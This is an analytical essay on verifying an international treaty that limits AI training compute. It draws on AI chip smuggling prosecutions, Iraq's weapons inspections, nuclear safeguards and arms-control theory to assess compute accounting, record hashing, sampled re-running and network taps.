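The simplest stories named customers officials could check. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China*, prosecutors accused the operators of ALX Solutions, a California company, of exporting chips worth tens of millions of dollars. ALX had told its supplier that its customers were in Singapore and Japan. According to Devdiscourse's *Two Chinese nationals in California accused of illegally shipping Nvidia AI chips*, an American export officer in Singapore could not confirm that the chips on a $28.5 million invoice had arrived,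 and the named buyer did not exist at its listed address. Digital Watch's *Chinese nationals accused of bypassing US export controls on AI chips* adds that payments allegedly came from Hong Kong and mainland China.

The source of the funding also contradicted the cover story in a Texas case. Alan Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, in a scheme involving at least $160 million worth of chips. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* says that more than $50 million in funding came from China. Hsu had told the computer maker Lenovo that one order was for an AI company in Thailand, according to The Wire China, but federal agents detained the shipment in Atlanta. Prosecutors allege that after agents seized goods from another man's company, he discussed what story might get them released.

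Other defendants allegedly used a fake real estate business in Florida, according to Bloomberg's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025). In another case, defendants allegedly used a certificate naming a false end user. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* reports that border officers in that case searched a defendant's phone and found messages about shipping the chips to China through Thailand.

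The largest case involves about $2.5 billion worth of servers that a Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, prosecutors allege that the defendants sent many of them to China and set out thousands of non-working replicas for inspectors. One of the three, a broker, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to charges that included conspiring to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that another, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, denies the charges.

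An inspector who only counted the boxes could have mistaken the replicas for real servers. Switching one on would have shown that it was fake. But a real server that had just spent 90 days on a forbidden training run would pass that test.

Prosecutors disclose little about how these investigations began, so informants may have played a larger part than is publicly known. In Singapore, a separate fraud inquiry into server shipments started with an anonymous tip, according to Fortune (2025).

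In all these cases the lie was about where the chips were or who had bought them, and officials could check the claim against an address, a bank transfer or a shipment. A state that broke the reference case's rule at a declared site would not have to lie about either. A government can also order many of its own institutions to keep false records, while smugglers have to deceive banks, suppliers and customs officers.

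Prosecutions are also a biased sample, because cover stories that work don't lead to court cases. By November 2026 the United States had charged 17 people in six investigations, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Even a story that eventually fails can last long enough for several 90-day training runs. Prosecutors date the start of the $2.5 billion scheme to about October 2023 and made their first arrests in March 2026.

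### Megaspeed's missing chips

The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is much harder to settle because the company has real data centers. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to press reports cited by C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade. Bloomberg's reporting, as summarized by Epoch AI, suggests that the company's Malaysian data centers hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department had announced no charges against it by early December 2026.

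Some of the evidence about Megaspeed is ambiguous. A letter from the Office of Senator Cotton cites a report that the company's offices were nearly empty and that American officials found restricted chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data center. The empty offices look suspicious, but the boxed chips had not gone to China, and a company that expanded too fast might also have chips it could not yet use. Megaspeed's money troubles are consistent with either smuggling or overexpansion. The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit* reports that an affiliate fell behind on a land purchase and that a data center operator gave capacity meant for Megaspeed to another company.

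Inspections have not settled the matter either. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that American officials, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all visited and found no evidence of illicit transfers. But the ministry said in November 2026 that the company's Malaysian unit "has never been cleared", according to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that on November 12 Megaspeed said it had hired an American law firm to count its chips. A complete and independent count could largely establish where the chips are, but it would not show who had been using them remotely, or for what.

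Serial numbers gave firmer evidence in a related case. In late November, Bloomberg reported that a system with 72 restricted Nvidia chips was in a Shanghai data center linked to a former Megaspeed executive, and identified the chips from serial numbers in Chinese documents. The manufacturer, Gigabyte, traced them to a shipment it had made to a Malaysian customer it would not name, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Chinese central bank records also showed that companies linked to the same executive had used computing equipment to raise financing, much of it listed as being at that site. A company that borrows to pay for secret hardware has to tell the lender what it is offering as security.

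### The price of looking guilty

On November 23, 2026, without waiting for proof, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six related companies on a trade blacklist because of a "significant risk" of diversion. Suppliers now need licenses to sell them American technology, and officials will normally refuse. One of the six is a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which calls the listing a mistake and says it will challenge it, according to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*. If Alibaba is right, its subsidiary is being penalized for a suspicion it did nothing to cause.

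An innocent state could face the same problem under an AI treaty. Suppose its rival starts with a 50% suspicion. The state says that its data centers serve customers, but a guilty state would say the same thing just as easily. The statement's likelihood ratio is 1, so the rival's suspicion stays at 50% unless someone can check the claim. To lower suspicion, an honest state has to do something that would be difficult or impossible for a cheat, such as installing tamper-resistant meters before a training run starts.

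### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Iraq's case shows that suspicion can outlast inspections even when the accused is telling the truth. In 2001 and 2002, American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA judged that they were for centrifuges, while Iraq said they were for artillery rockets. Specialists in the US Department of Energy thought the tubes poorly suited to enrichment, and their 81 mm diameter matched that of a rocket Iraq already made.

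UN rules restricted Iraq's imports of aluminum tubes, so Iraq had reason to hide its purchases even if it wanted the tubes for rockets. Its secrecy was therefore weak evidence of a nuclear weapons program.

Inspectors returned in November 2002. On March 7, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence that Iraq wanted the tubes for anything but rockets, and no sign that it had revived its nuclear program. Iraq had handed over design documents, purchase records and minutes of meetings. Nine days later Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the agency had underestimated Iraq before, which it had in the 1980s. The invasion of Iraq began that week.

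The claim about mobile germ laboratories came mainly from an Iraqi refugee in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom American analysts had little chance to question directly. He described trucks driving through a building near Baghdad, but satellite pictures showed a wall across the route. A US presidential commission reported in 2005 that analysts had explained the wall away as possibly a temporary structure Iraq had built to deceive them. Inspectors who visited the site in February 2003 found nothing to support his account.

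After the invasion, American forces found two trailers with tanks and pipes. Iraqis said the equipment made hydrogen for weather balloons. In a May 2003 paper, the CIA treated that explanation as a plausible cover story and called the trailers the strongest evidence yet of a hidden biological program. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country for banned weapons, concluded in 2004 that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had lied.

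The group also concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes, and that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and destroyed its chemical stocks that year, apart from a small number of old shells. Although Washington was wrong about the weapons, it had some grounds for distrusting Saddam Hussein, who had hoped to rebuild some of them once sanctions ended and had let Iran believe that he might still have them.

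Iraq had also made its innocence hard to prove by secretly destroying many weapons in 1991, with no UN inspectors present and few records. In early 2003 it dug up bomb fragments and offered to test the soil where it said it had dumped anthrax. Hans Blix, who led the chemical and biological inspectors, replied that even a good measurement of what Iraq had dumped would not show how much it had produced.

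Some of the resistance to the inspectors' findings was reasonable in principle. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure that a state is cheating and thinks a cheating state would pass inspection 80% of the time. A clean result should lower the analyst's suspicion only to about 76%. Iraq's earlier lies about Al Hakam gave analysts reason to think it was that good at hiding things. The mistake was to treat the wall and the hydrogen as signs of deception, since no evidence could then have counted in Iraq's favor. The US government also had other reasons for war, so better analysis might not have prevented it.

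### Which states gain

How much an ordinary-looking data center helps a cheating state depends on what its rival does when in doubt. If a treaty allows a response only to proof, the state has to keep suspicion from becoming proof for about the length of the training run, perhaps 90 days. The smugglers' much cruder cover stories lasted longer than that. If the rival assumes the worst, as Washington did in 2003, the cover story helps a cheating state very little, and an honest state faces the same response as a guilty one.

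A cover story is most useful to the countries with the largest AI industries, where one more giant data center needs no explanation. It might be harder to maintain in the United States than in China, because American companies answer to shareholders, courts and journalists whom their government does not control. However, commercial records from inside China did help to expose the servers in Shanghai.

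An honest government in either country would therefore have its own reason to want evidence that a cheat could not fake, even if providing it meant giving up some secrecy.

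## How the value of an inspection changes

Governments usually offer such evidence by admitting inspectors, who look for undeclared sites, check what known sites do, and account for everything the state has declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how IAEA inspectors measure declared material at declared plants and check that the buildings match their plans. To find undeclared sites, they depend heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies. The agency's early system concentrated on declared plants and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, though Baker notes that every weapons program it missed came to light or ended before producing a bomb.

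Baker and colleagues divide AI verification in much the same way. Inspectors would have to establish that no hidden clusters exist, that declared computing matched the operator's description and followed the rules, and that the declared clusters did no other computing. A state that wants to cheat will do so where it knows inspectors are least likely to catch it. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at known sites and 20% at hidden ones, the state will build a hidden site, and the chance of catching it is about 20%.

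### One day at a plant and one day at a data center

| Job | One day at an enrichment plant | One day at an AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| Finding undeclared sites | Dust that matches nothing the state has declared points to work elsewhere | Chips missing from the inventory may be running elsewhere |
| Checking what the site does | Swabs reveal which enrichment levels the plant has produced over several years | Instruments reveal what the chips are doing that day |
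| Accounting for what the state declared | Inspectors weigh and measure cylinders and compare them with the books | Inspectors count chips, but have only the operator's records of past computing |

Uranium dust remains after the work that produced it ends, so a late inspection can still find it, as one did at Kalaye Electric in Iran after months of delay. A 90-day AI training run would be over after a delay that long. Logs and weights might still exist at the data center, but the owner would have had months to delete or move them.

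Even an unannounced visit can miss a secret training run. Suppose a state carries out one 90-day run a year at a declared site, and inspectors arrive on a random day with instruments that can always tell the run from lawful work. They have about a 25% chance of arriving during the run. If they find nothing wrong, a 5% suspicion falls only to about 3.8%, compared with 2.6% after the clean swab in the earlier example. Eleven such visits at random times during the year would have about a 95% chance of catching the run at least once. With two days' notice, the operator could save its progress, switch the chips to ordinary work and resume after the inspectors left.

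A short visit can still be useful. IAEA inspectors compare a plant's layout with its design to look for hidden rooms and piping, and Baker and colleagues suggest looking for rooms in a data center that could hold an extra cluster. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for power cables or generators that bypass the meters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, proposes that inspectors count the chips and set up cameras to check that none leave. Governments could start doing this immediately.

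An inspector with one day in a data center can probably do the most good by installing equipment that keeps recording afterwards. That equipment has to be in place before a forbidden run starts, so the parties must agree to it before anyone is under suspicion.

### Counting chip-hours

AI inspectors cannot measure past training as nuclear inspectors measure isotopes, so most proposals rely on compute accounting, which compares the chip-hours a data center could have delivered with the workloads its records explain:

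unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − chip-hours that checked records explain

A site with 100,000 chips can deliver 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the records account for 95% of them, the remaining 10.8 million could supply about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip. The unexplained 5% could therefore hide a training run of more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and places extra duties on its developer.

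How complete the records have to be depends on the treaty's limit and the size of the site. This table gives the share of chip-hours that the records must explain, over 90 days, to rule out a hidden run at each limit:

| Limit | Chip-hours needed for a run | Share to explain at 100,000 chips | Share to explain at 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.69 million | 99.7% | 99.97% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | 96.8% | 99.7% |
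| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | 68% | 96.8% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 694 million | None, because the site is too small | 68% |

Material accountancy has the same weakness at large reprocessing plants. In both fields the error grows with the size of the site, while the forbidden amount does not. But a significant quantity depends mostly on physics, whereas negotiators would have to keep lowering a compute limit as algorithms improved.

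Inspectors who distrust a plant's books can also weigh the uranium again. Nobody can remeasure last month's chip-hours, so the accounts depend on records made at the time. Even an honest operator has chips that sit idle or break down. If 10% of the chip-hours at the 100,000-chip site were idle, the operator would have to prove that 21.6 million chip-hours went unused. A power meter could help, because idle chips draw much less electricity than busy ones.

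Baker and colleagues prefer to account for chips because they are specialized and bulky, whereas electricity has many other uses, and data and algorithms take up little space. But it is hard to estimate how many chip-hours a declared workload should have used, since some workloads run at less than 1% of a chip's peak speed and others at around 90%.

Suppose an operator declares a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on chips that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of peak speed the run takes 69 million chip-hours, and at 50% it takes 56 million. If inspectors assume 40% but the operator has secretly reached 50%, the operator has about 14 million chip-hours to spare, enough for another 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If inspectors assume 50% and an honest operator manages only 40%, they may suspect it of using those 14 million chip-hours for undeclared work.

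Baker and colleagues propose assuming that operators work efficiently and offering technical help to honest ones that fall short. They note that training runs already commonly reach about 50% efficiency. They also suggest checking that a chip's power use and other physical readings fit the declared workload, which would make an unexpectedly efficient program easier to notice.

### Fixing the records in advance

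An operator who writes the records could rewrite them when inspectors announce a visit. Hashes can prevent this. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different hash, and it is practically impossible to recover the file from its hash or to write a different file with the same hash.

An operator can send inspectors a hash of each day's records without revealing their contents. When the inspectors later ask for a particular day's records, they can recompute the hash to see whether anyone has changed them. If Iraq had submitted hashes in 1988, inspectors would have immediately spotted the delivery documents it later "recreated" for its growth media.

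A hash shows when a record existed, but not that the record is true. A state that plans to deceive can submit the hash of a false record on the first day. Inspectors therefore also have to test whether the chips did the work described in the records.

### Re-running a sample

Inspectors can test a record by repeating part of the work on their own chips and comparing the results. For training, they repeat the steps between two checkpoints. For inference, they give the model some of the same requests and compare its answers with the recorded ones. Baker and colleagues propose checking a physics simulation in a similar way, by repeating the calculation between two saved states.

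Repeating everything would need another data center of the same size, so inspectors would choose segments at random. If a fraction f of the segments is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one false segment is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the segments are false, 60 random checks have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one of them. The total number of segments hardly matters, just as a pollster needs about the same sample for a large country as for a small one. If the site's 216 million chip-hours are divided into 100,000 equal segments, 60 segments contain about 130,000 chip-hours, or 0.06% of the work. Inspectors with 1,000 chips could repeat that work in about five and a half days.

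Inspectors need more checks when a smaller share of the records is false. A cheat with 100,000 chips needs to falsify only about 3.2% of its records to hide a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, so inspectors would need 92 checks for a 95% chance of finding a false one. At a site with a million chips, that share could be as low as 0.32%, and they would need about 930.

Passing these checks would help an honest state much more than a clean swab does. If a cheating state would have to falsify 5% of its segments, passing 60 checks would cut a 5% suspicion of cheating to about 0.24%. Outside observation barely changes that 5% either way, so the checks would give an honest state with a large AI industry a way to clear its declared sites.

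This assumes that each check is reliable. If a check missed half of the false segments, 60 checks would catch the cheating only about 78% of the time, and inspectors would need 119 to get back to 95%. False alarms are worse. If 1% of honest segments wrongly failed the test, 60 checks would produce at least one failure at 45% of honest sites and 97% of cheating ones. Finding at least one failure would then raise a 5% suspicion of cheating only to about 10%.

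Honest segments can fail inspection because AI chips don't always give the same answer twice. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total depends slightly on the order, and a chip doing thousands of additions at once may not use the same order each time. A model's answer can also depend on which other requests the chip processed alongside it. Baker and colleagues suggest recording those groups of requests and any random numbers, and doing inference with whole numbers, whose sums don't depend on the order. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, instead proposes that operators record enough detail, such as the software version and the number of requests in each group, for inspectors to reproduce the rounding exactly.

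Cheats can also design records to pass random checks. One method is to join the records of two different runs. Every segment except the one at the join is real, so if the records contain 100,000 segments, 60 random checks have a 0.06% chance of hitting it. Inspectors would need a test that takes little enough computation to run on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights. Cheats could also submit a "training" program that copies finished weights out of the data file instead of calculating them. Baker and colleagues list possible defenses against both methods, but such defenses have had only limited testing. Inspectors would also have to detect programs padded with pointless calculations to use up chip-hours, a task Baker and colleagues consider especially difficult.

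### Monitoring the network

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing taps where a data center connects to the outside world and hashing everything that enters or leaves. The operator keeps the data and the inspectors receive only the hashes. Inspectors can later pick hashes and require the operator to submit the matching data for testing in a secure facility. The operator fails the test if it cannot produce the data or if the data it produces has a different hash.

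The design is meant to make the equipment acceptable to both sides. A splitter, a simple glass part that divides a beam of light, sends the operator a copy of each hash, so the operator can confirm that nothing else is leaving the building. The device also overwrites spare fields in the traffic and changes its timing, because an operator could hide messages in either.

These taps would make it hard to get the results of a forbidden run out, though they would not detect the run directly. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 1.6 trillion bits. A hidden channel that carried a million bits a second could send it out in under three weeks. If the device limited hidden channels to a thousand bits a second, the transfer would take about 50 years. But someone could carry the weights out on a storage drive, so Cankaya and colleagues assume that monitors also guard the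 building. A state might also leave the model inside and smuggle out only its answers. At a thousand bits a second, a page of text would take less than half a minute.

Taps inside the data center could capture the results that chips exchange during training. That traffic is much heavier, and Baker and colleagues say monitoring all of it would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware next to the chips. Taps that capture only part of it would be easier to install, but might work better as a supplement to re-running than as an independent check.

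Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between chips instead. Inspectors would divide a site into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The slow links could carry text to and from customers but not the much larger data exchanges that training requires. A single group would need more than six years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP at the rate assumed here.

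An inspector can check a cable in an afternoon, so a limit on connections would restore some of the value of a short visit. The limit would suit sites that only do inference. But the reference case also permits training, so some data centers would need fast connections throughout. Elsewhere, better methods for training over slow links could weaken the limit.

### Staying on site

Taps, meters and cameras are useful only if nobody bypasses them. The 2026 working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes continuous monitoring of the perimeter, the cabling and everyone who enters, along with random inspections of the equipment. It treats seals as one layer of protection, because a capable state might learn to defeat them.

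An interruption in monitoring would do more damage to verification at a data center than at a nuclear plant. The IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's enriched uranium, but inspectors could weigh and measure the cylinders again if they found them. If monitoring of 100,000 chips lapsed for 90 days, inspectors would miss 216 million chip-hours, enough for about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Nobody could reconstruct what the chips did without trusting the operator's files.

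Monitors could at least prevent a hidden run from continuing. The working draft describes filling a cluster's memory with random numbers and then asking for some of them back. If the chips can return the right numbers quickly enough, they have no room left to store a half-finished model. The draft estimates this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of chips and hours for its drives. A copy stored elsewhere would survive, so overwriting the memory would help only if monitors also controlled what came back into the building.

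The treaty would need a procedure for gaps and failed checks, since many would have innocent causes. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate more closely, and then run more intrusive tests. In an extreme case, inspectors could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters while they investigate. That would be very expensive for an innocent company, which is a reason to reduce false alarms before a treaty takes effect.

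### Three reports on whether this could work

Three reports, one dated November 2024 and two from 2025, judge whether such a system could verify an agreement between rival states.

Baker and colleagues, in a working paper from RAND, an American research organization, conclude that states could eventually build six layers of verification. Each would cover all three jobs:

- security features built into the chips, which would keep signed records of their work
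- network taps
- sensors for power use and similar measurements, combined with re-running
- programs that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The first three methods depend on equipment that a hostile state cannot secretly defeat. Relying on the chips themselves is the hardest, because each side may distrust the other's manufacturers, and individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Insecure chips might also need replacing, which would cost $120 billion for 4 million H100s at $30,000 each. Taps and sensors avoid much of this problem because they are simpler, separate devices that engineers could add to existing chips.

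The other three layers depend on people talking. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report lists 287 contributors, and Google's Gemini report lists 1,254. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors control, so that a whistleblower's visit would not stand out. But a state could limit a secret run to a small, loyal group, and may need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

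Baker and colleagues call the six layers largely independent. If each independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, all six would miss it less than 2% of the time. That figure seems optimistic, because some layers would probably fail together. Whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence work all fail if the same few people keep quiet, and a state that could secretly get past the guards might defeat both taps and sensors. If the six behaved more like three independent layers, they would miss about 12% of violations.

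In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues make four pessimistic assumptions: developers can train models across scattered small data centers with little loss of efficiency, algorithms improve quickly, military and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and a treaty may have to cover that work in detail. From these, they conclude that states could not verify rules about computing in data centers today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme would need purpose-built verification hardware in data centers and another data center, checked by both sides, where inspectors could test confidential records. They expect rules for AI in weapons to remain hard to verify even after five years.

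Scher and Thiergart think that verifying many agreements is likely feasible even if governments need it very soon, although most of the methods they review require years of research. They assume strong political will and argue that intrusive physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. Harack and colleagues look for methods that would also work when states insist on protecting their secrets, so the two reports disagree less than they seem to. Whether verification is possible now depends heavily on how much access governments would accept.

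### What exists so far

| Tool | State of development by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chip counts, cameras, seals and interviews | Established methods in other fields |
| Hashes | Standard software |
| Network taps | In use at stock exchanges and for company security, but not yet hardened against a hostile state |
| Device that hashes a data center's outside traffic | A design, published in April 2026 |
| Exact re-running of a model's answers | Shown in software for one small model with about 4 billion weights |
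| Re-running segments of training | Limited experiments |
| Wiping the chips' memory | Early experiments |
| Data center that both sides trust | Proposals |

Researchers have also tested using power sensors to detect training, mostly on single chips or in simulation. They have not yet tested the whole system at a large site against a skilled team trying to cheat.

Some of the missing equipment may not take long to build. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small engineering team could demonstrate their device in a few months. Persuading two rival governments that it has no flaws would be much harder, and installation would also be a large project. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise accounting might require a sensor or tap for every AI chip, or millions of devices in total. Using one per rack would be cheaper but would leave a larger margin of error.

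### Chips outside the accounts

Even perfect accounts would cover only declared chips, just as the IAEA's accounts at Tuwaitha did not cover Iraq's secret magnets. Dust sometimes carries traces of hidden nuclear work to a declared site, but a hidden cluster leaves no traces on the chips at a declared site. Cankaya and colleagues say their device does not address undeclared computing.

The remedy would be to account for the chips themselves, which Baker and colleagues propose doing by following random samples of them from the factory to their destruction. The arithmetic looks encouraging at first. If a state had diverted 160,000 chips, or 0.8% of a world stock of about 20 million, inspectors who looked for 380 randomly chosen chips would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

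But roughly a million chips, or about 5% of that stock, already can't be traced through public records. If 5% were missing for innocent reasons, a sample of 380 would turn up about 19 missing chips without any diversion and 22 with it, and inspectors could not tell those results apart. Sampling should work much better for new chips, which could be registered at the factory under a treaty, and worst for chips sold before anyone kept a complete list.

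Manufacturers could also make chips that refuse to run without a license that expires regularly. A hidden cluster would then stop working unless its owner obtained new licenses or defeated the lock. Baker and colleagues warn that such locks are technically difficult, and that whoever controlled the licenses could switch off another country's AI industry. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any such shutdown.

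If the treaty also required states to declare their large clusters, one day at a suspected hidden site could be enough to prove a violation. An inspector who found 100,000 undeclared chips would not need to know what they had computed. The owner could not easily remove the chips in time, because the servers would weigh more than 1,600 metric tons.

Small sites are harder to inspect. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP spread over a year needs only about 800 chips, which fit into 100 servers weighing about 13 tons. A truck could take them away while the two governments argued about the visit. The inspectors would then find an empty building with heavy power and cooling equipment, which a bankrupt bitcoin mine might also leave behind.

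## What closer inspection gives away

To determine what a data center has been doing, inspectors would need meters beside the chips, taps on the cables, guards at the doors, and access to code and checkpoints. They would also learn things unrelated to the treaty, such as how the owner trains its best models and which government agencies use its chips. A government might refuse that access even if it did not intend to cheat.

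### Why honest states refuse inspectors

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals seldom agree to limit arms when both should often gain from the savings. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect. They argue that inspectors looking for banned weapons may also learn how to defeat the permitted ones.

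In their model, one state may secretly arm, and its rival may respond with war or an arms buildup of its own. A deal has to meet two conditions. Monitoring must make cheating unattractive, but it must not reveal so much that the rival would rather attack than keep the deal. Leaving out the model's discount on future gains, the condition for deterring a cheat is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret weapons effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that monitors catch one that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides a war or an arms race, which the cheat loses if anyone finds out. G is how much better off the cheat is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying.

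Suppose, with invented numbers, that λ is 0.1, S is 10 and k is 1. Monitors then need at least a one-in-three chance of catching the effort if G is 50, and at least two in three if G is 80. Suppose also that any inspections with a better than even chance of catching it would expose enough weaknesses to tempt the rival to attack. A deal is then possible when G is 50, with a detection chance between a third and a half, but no level of monitoring works when G is 80.

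If inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat, because the parties could keep adding inspectors until cheating was no longer worthwhile. For AI, the temptation to cheat, G, depends on what governments expect from winning the race. If they expect a small lead to bring lasting dominance, a deal needs much closer monitoring than if they expect rivals to catch up within months.

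Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three sets of negotiations, covering arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their largest warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and was hard to hide from spies. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, since a factory making civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Britain refused to admit inspectors because they would have exposed its weakness. Its military stocks had run so low that the minister responsible for the navy spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and the government feared that if France found out, it would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it.

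Iraq had a more personal reason for refusing in the 1990s, because inspections could put Saddam Hussein himself at risk. Inspectors looking for hidden weapons needed to enter his palaces and question the security agency that had concealed the weapons programs. The same agency guarded Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, the CIA placed agents on inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Recordings captured after the invasion show Iraqi officials discussing whether particular inspections would endanger the regime.

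This explains much of Iraq's obstruction, which Washington took as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman go further, arguing that the 2003 war would not have happened without the conflict between transparency and security. That seems too strong, since Iraq let inspectors into one of the palaces in December 2002 and the invasion still went ahead.

### Which technologies are hardest to control

The conflict is worse for some technologies than for others, and Vaynman and Volpe try to explain why with their two measures, distinguishability and integration.

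How easily monitors can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one depends on what the equipment looks like, how developers make the military version, where and how armed forces deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert the civilian version. When the two are hard to tell apart, monitors need more information to detect cheating.

A technology's integration depends on how many different jobs it does and how cheaply people can adopt it for new ones. High integration makes an inspection more dangerous for the state that allows it. Inspectors at a drone factory, for instance, might learn the weak points of other drones that use the same parts, see unrelated military equipment stored nearby, or learn how many armed drones the factory could make in a war. They might also see the power systems of its commercial drones, which would interest the company's foreign competitors.

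Vaynman and Volpe applied these measures to 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, and divided them into 29 cases because some changed over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970. Few obstacles to agreement. | 16 cases, including warships and artillery. Agreements rely on spying or on limited inspections. |
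| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. Agreements need intrusive inspections, which states can accept. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons, modern drones and modern biotechnology. The "dead zone", where agreements almost always fail. |

In the dead zone, monitors need the most access and states have the most to lose by granting it. Four of the five cases there produced no agreement. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which Vaynman and Volpe count as support for their theory because it has no inspections. The United States objected that the failed 2001 protocol would detect violations poorly and expose secrets, which fits the theory well.

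The counts alone are weak evidence. States reached agreements in three of the six cases where the technology was hard to distinguish but had few uses, compared with one of the five in the dead zone. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time. The scholars also made the ratings themselves, knowing how each negotiation had ended.

Their detailed histories are more persuasive, especially the contrast between missiles and satellites. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed freezing their missile forces. American satellites had found the main Soviet launch sites, but Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and similar launch pads. Washington asked for extensive inspections and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet military was putting its missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still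 flew from well-known open pads. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two sides signed limits in 1972 and 1979.

Satellites developed in the opposite direction. Early ones did only a few jobs, and American analysts could usually tell what they were for. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite could either repair it or wreck it, and armies, shipping companies and surveyors all depended on satellites. American and Soviet talks on banning antisatellite weapons stalled in 1978 and 1979, partly over whether the Space Shuttle counted as one. The two governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979, so hostility between them cannot fully explain the failure.

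In explaining the missile talks, Coe and Vaynman credit better satellite surveillance, whereas Vaynman and Volpe argue that the missiles themselves had become easier to recognize. Both changes happened at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, better sensors for monitoring AI might achieve little unless companies also built training sites that looked different from other data centers.

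### Nuclear technology had few other uses

Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart on this scheme, because much of a bomb program can pass for a lawful energy program. But the technology has few uses. Armies use it for a small set of missions, and in the economy it mainly generates electricity, at plants separate from other industry. So an inspector who sees everything in a uranium plant learns almost nothing about the country's tanks, aircraft or banks.

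Vaynman and Volpe infer that this is why states could accept intrusive inspections. In 1967, West German officials feared that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors to steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but they mentioned no wider military danger. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow confirm that West Germany was not building a bomb.

On this account, AI is harder to control than nuclear technology mainly because its civilian and military uses are integrated. The purpose of a nuclear facility or an AI data center is not visible from outside, but an inspector who enters a large AI data center may still be looking at equipment that serves banks, hospitals, spies and weapons designers on the same day.

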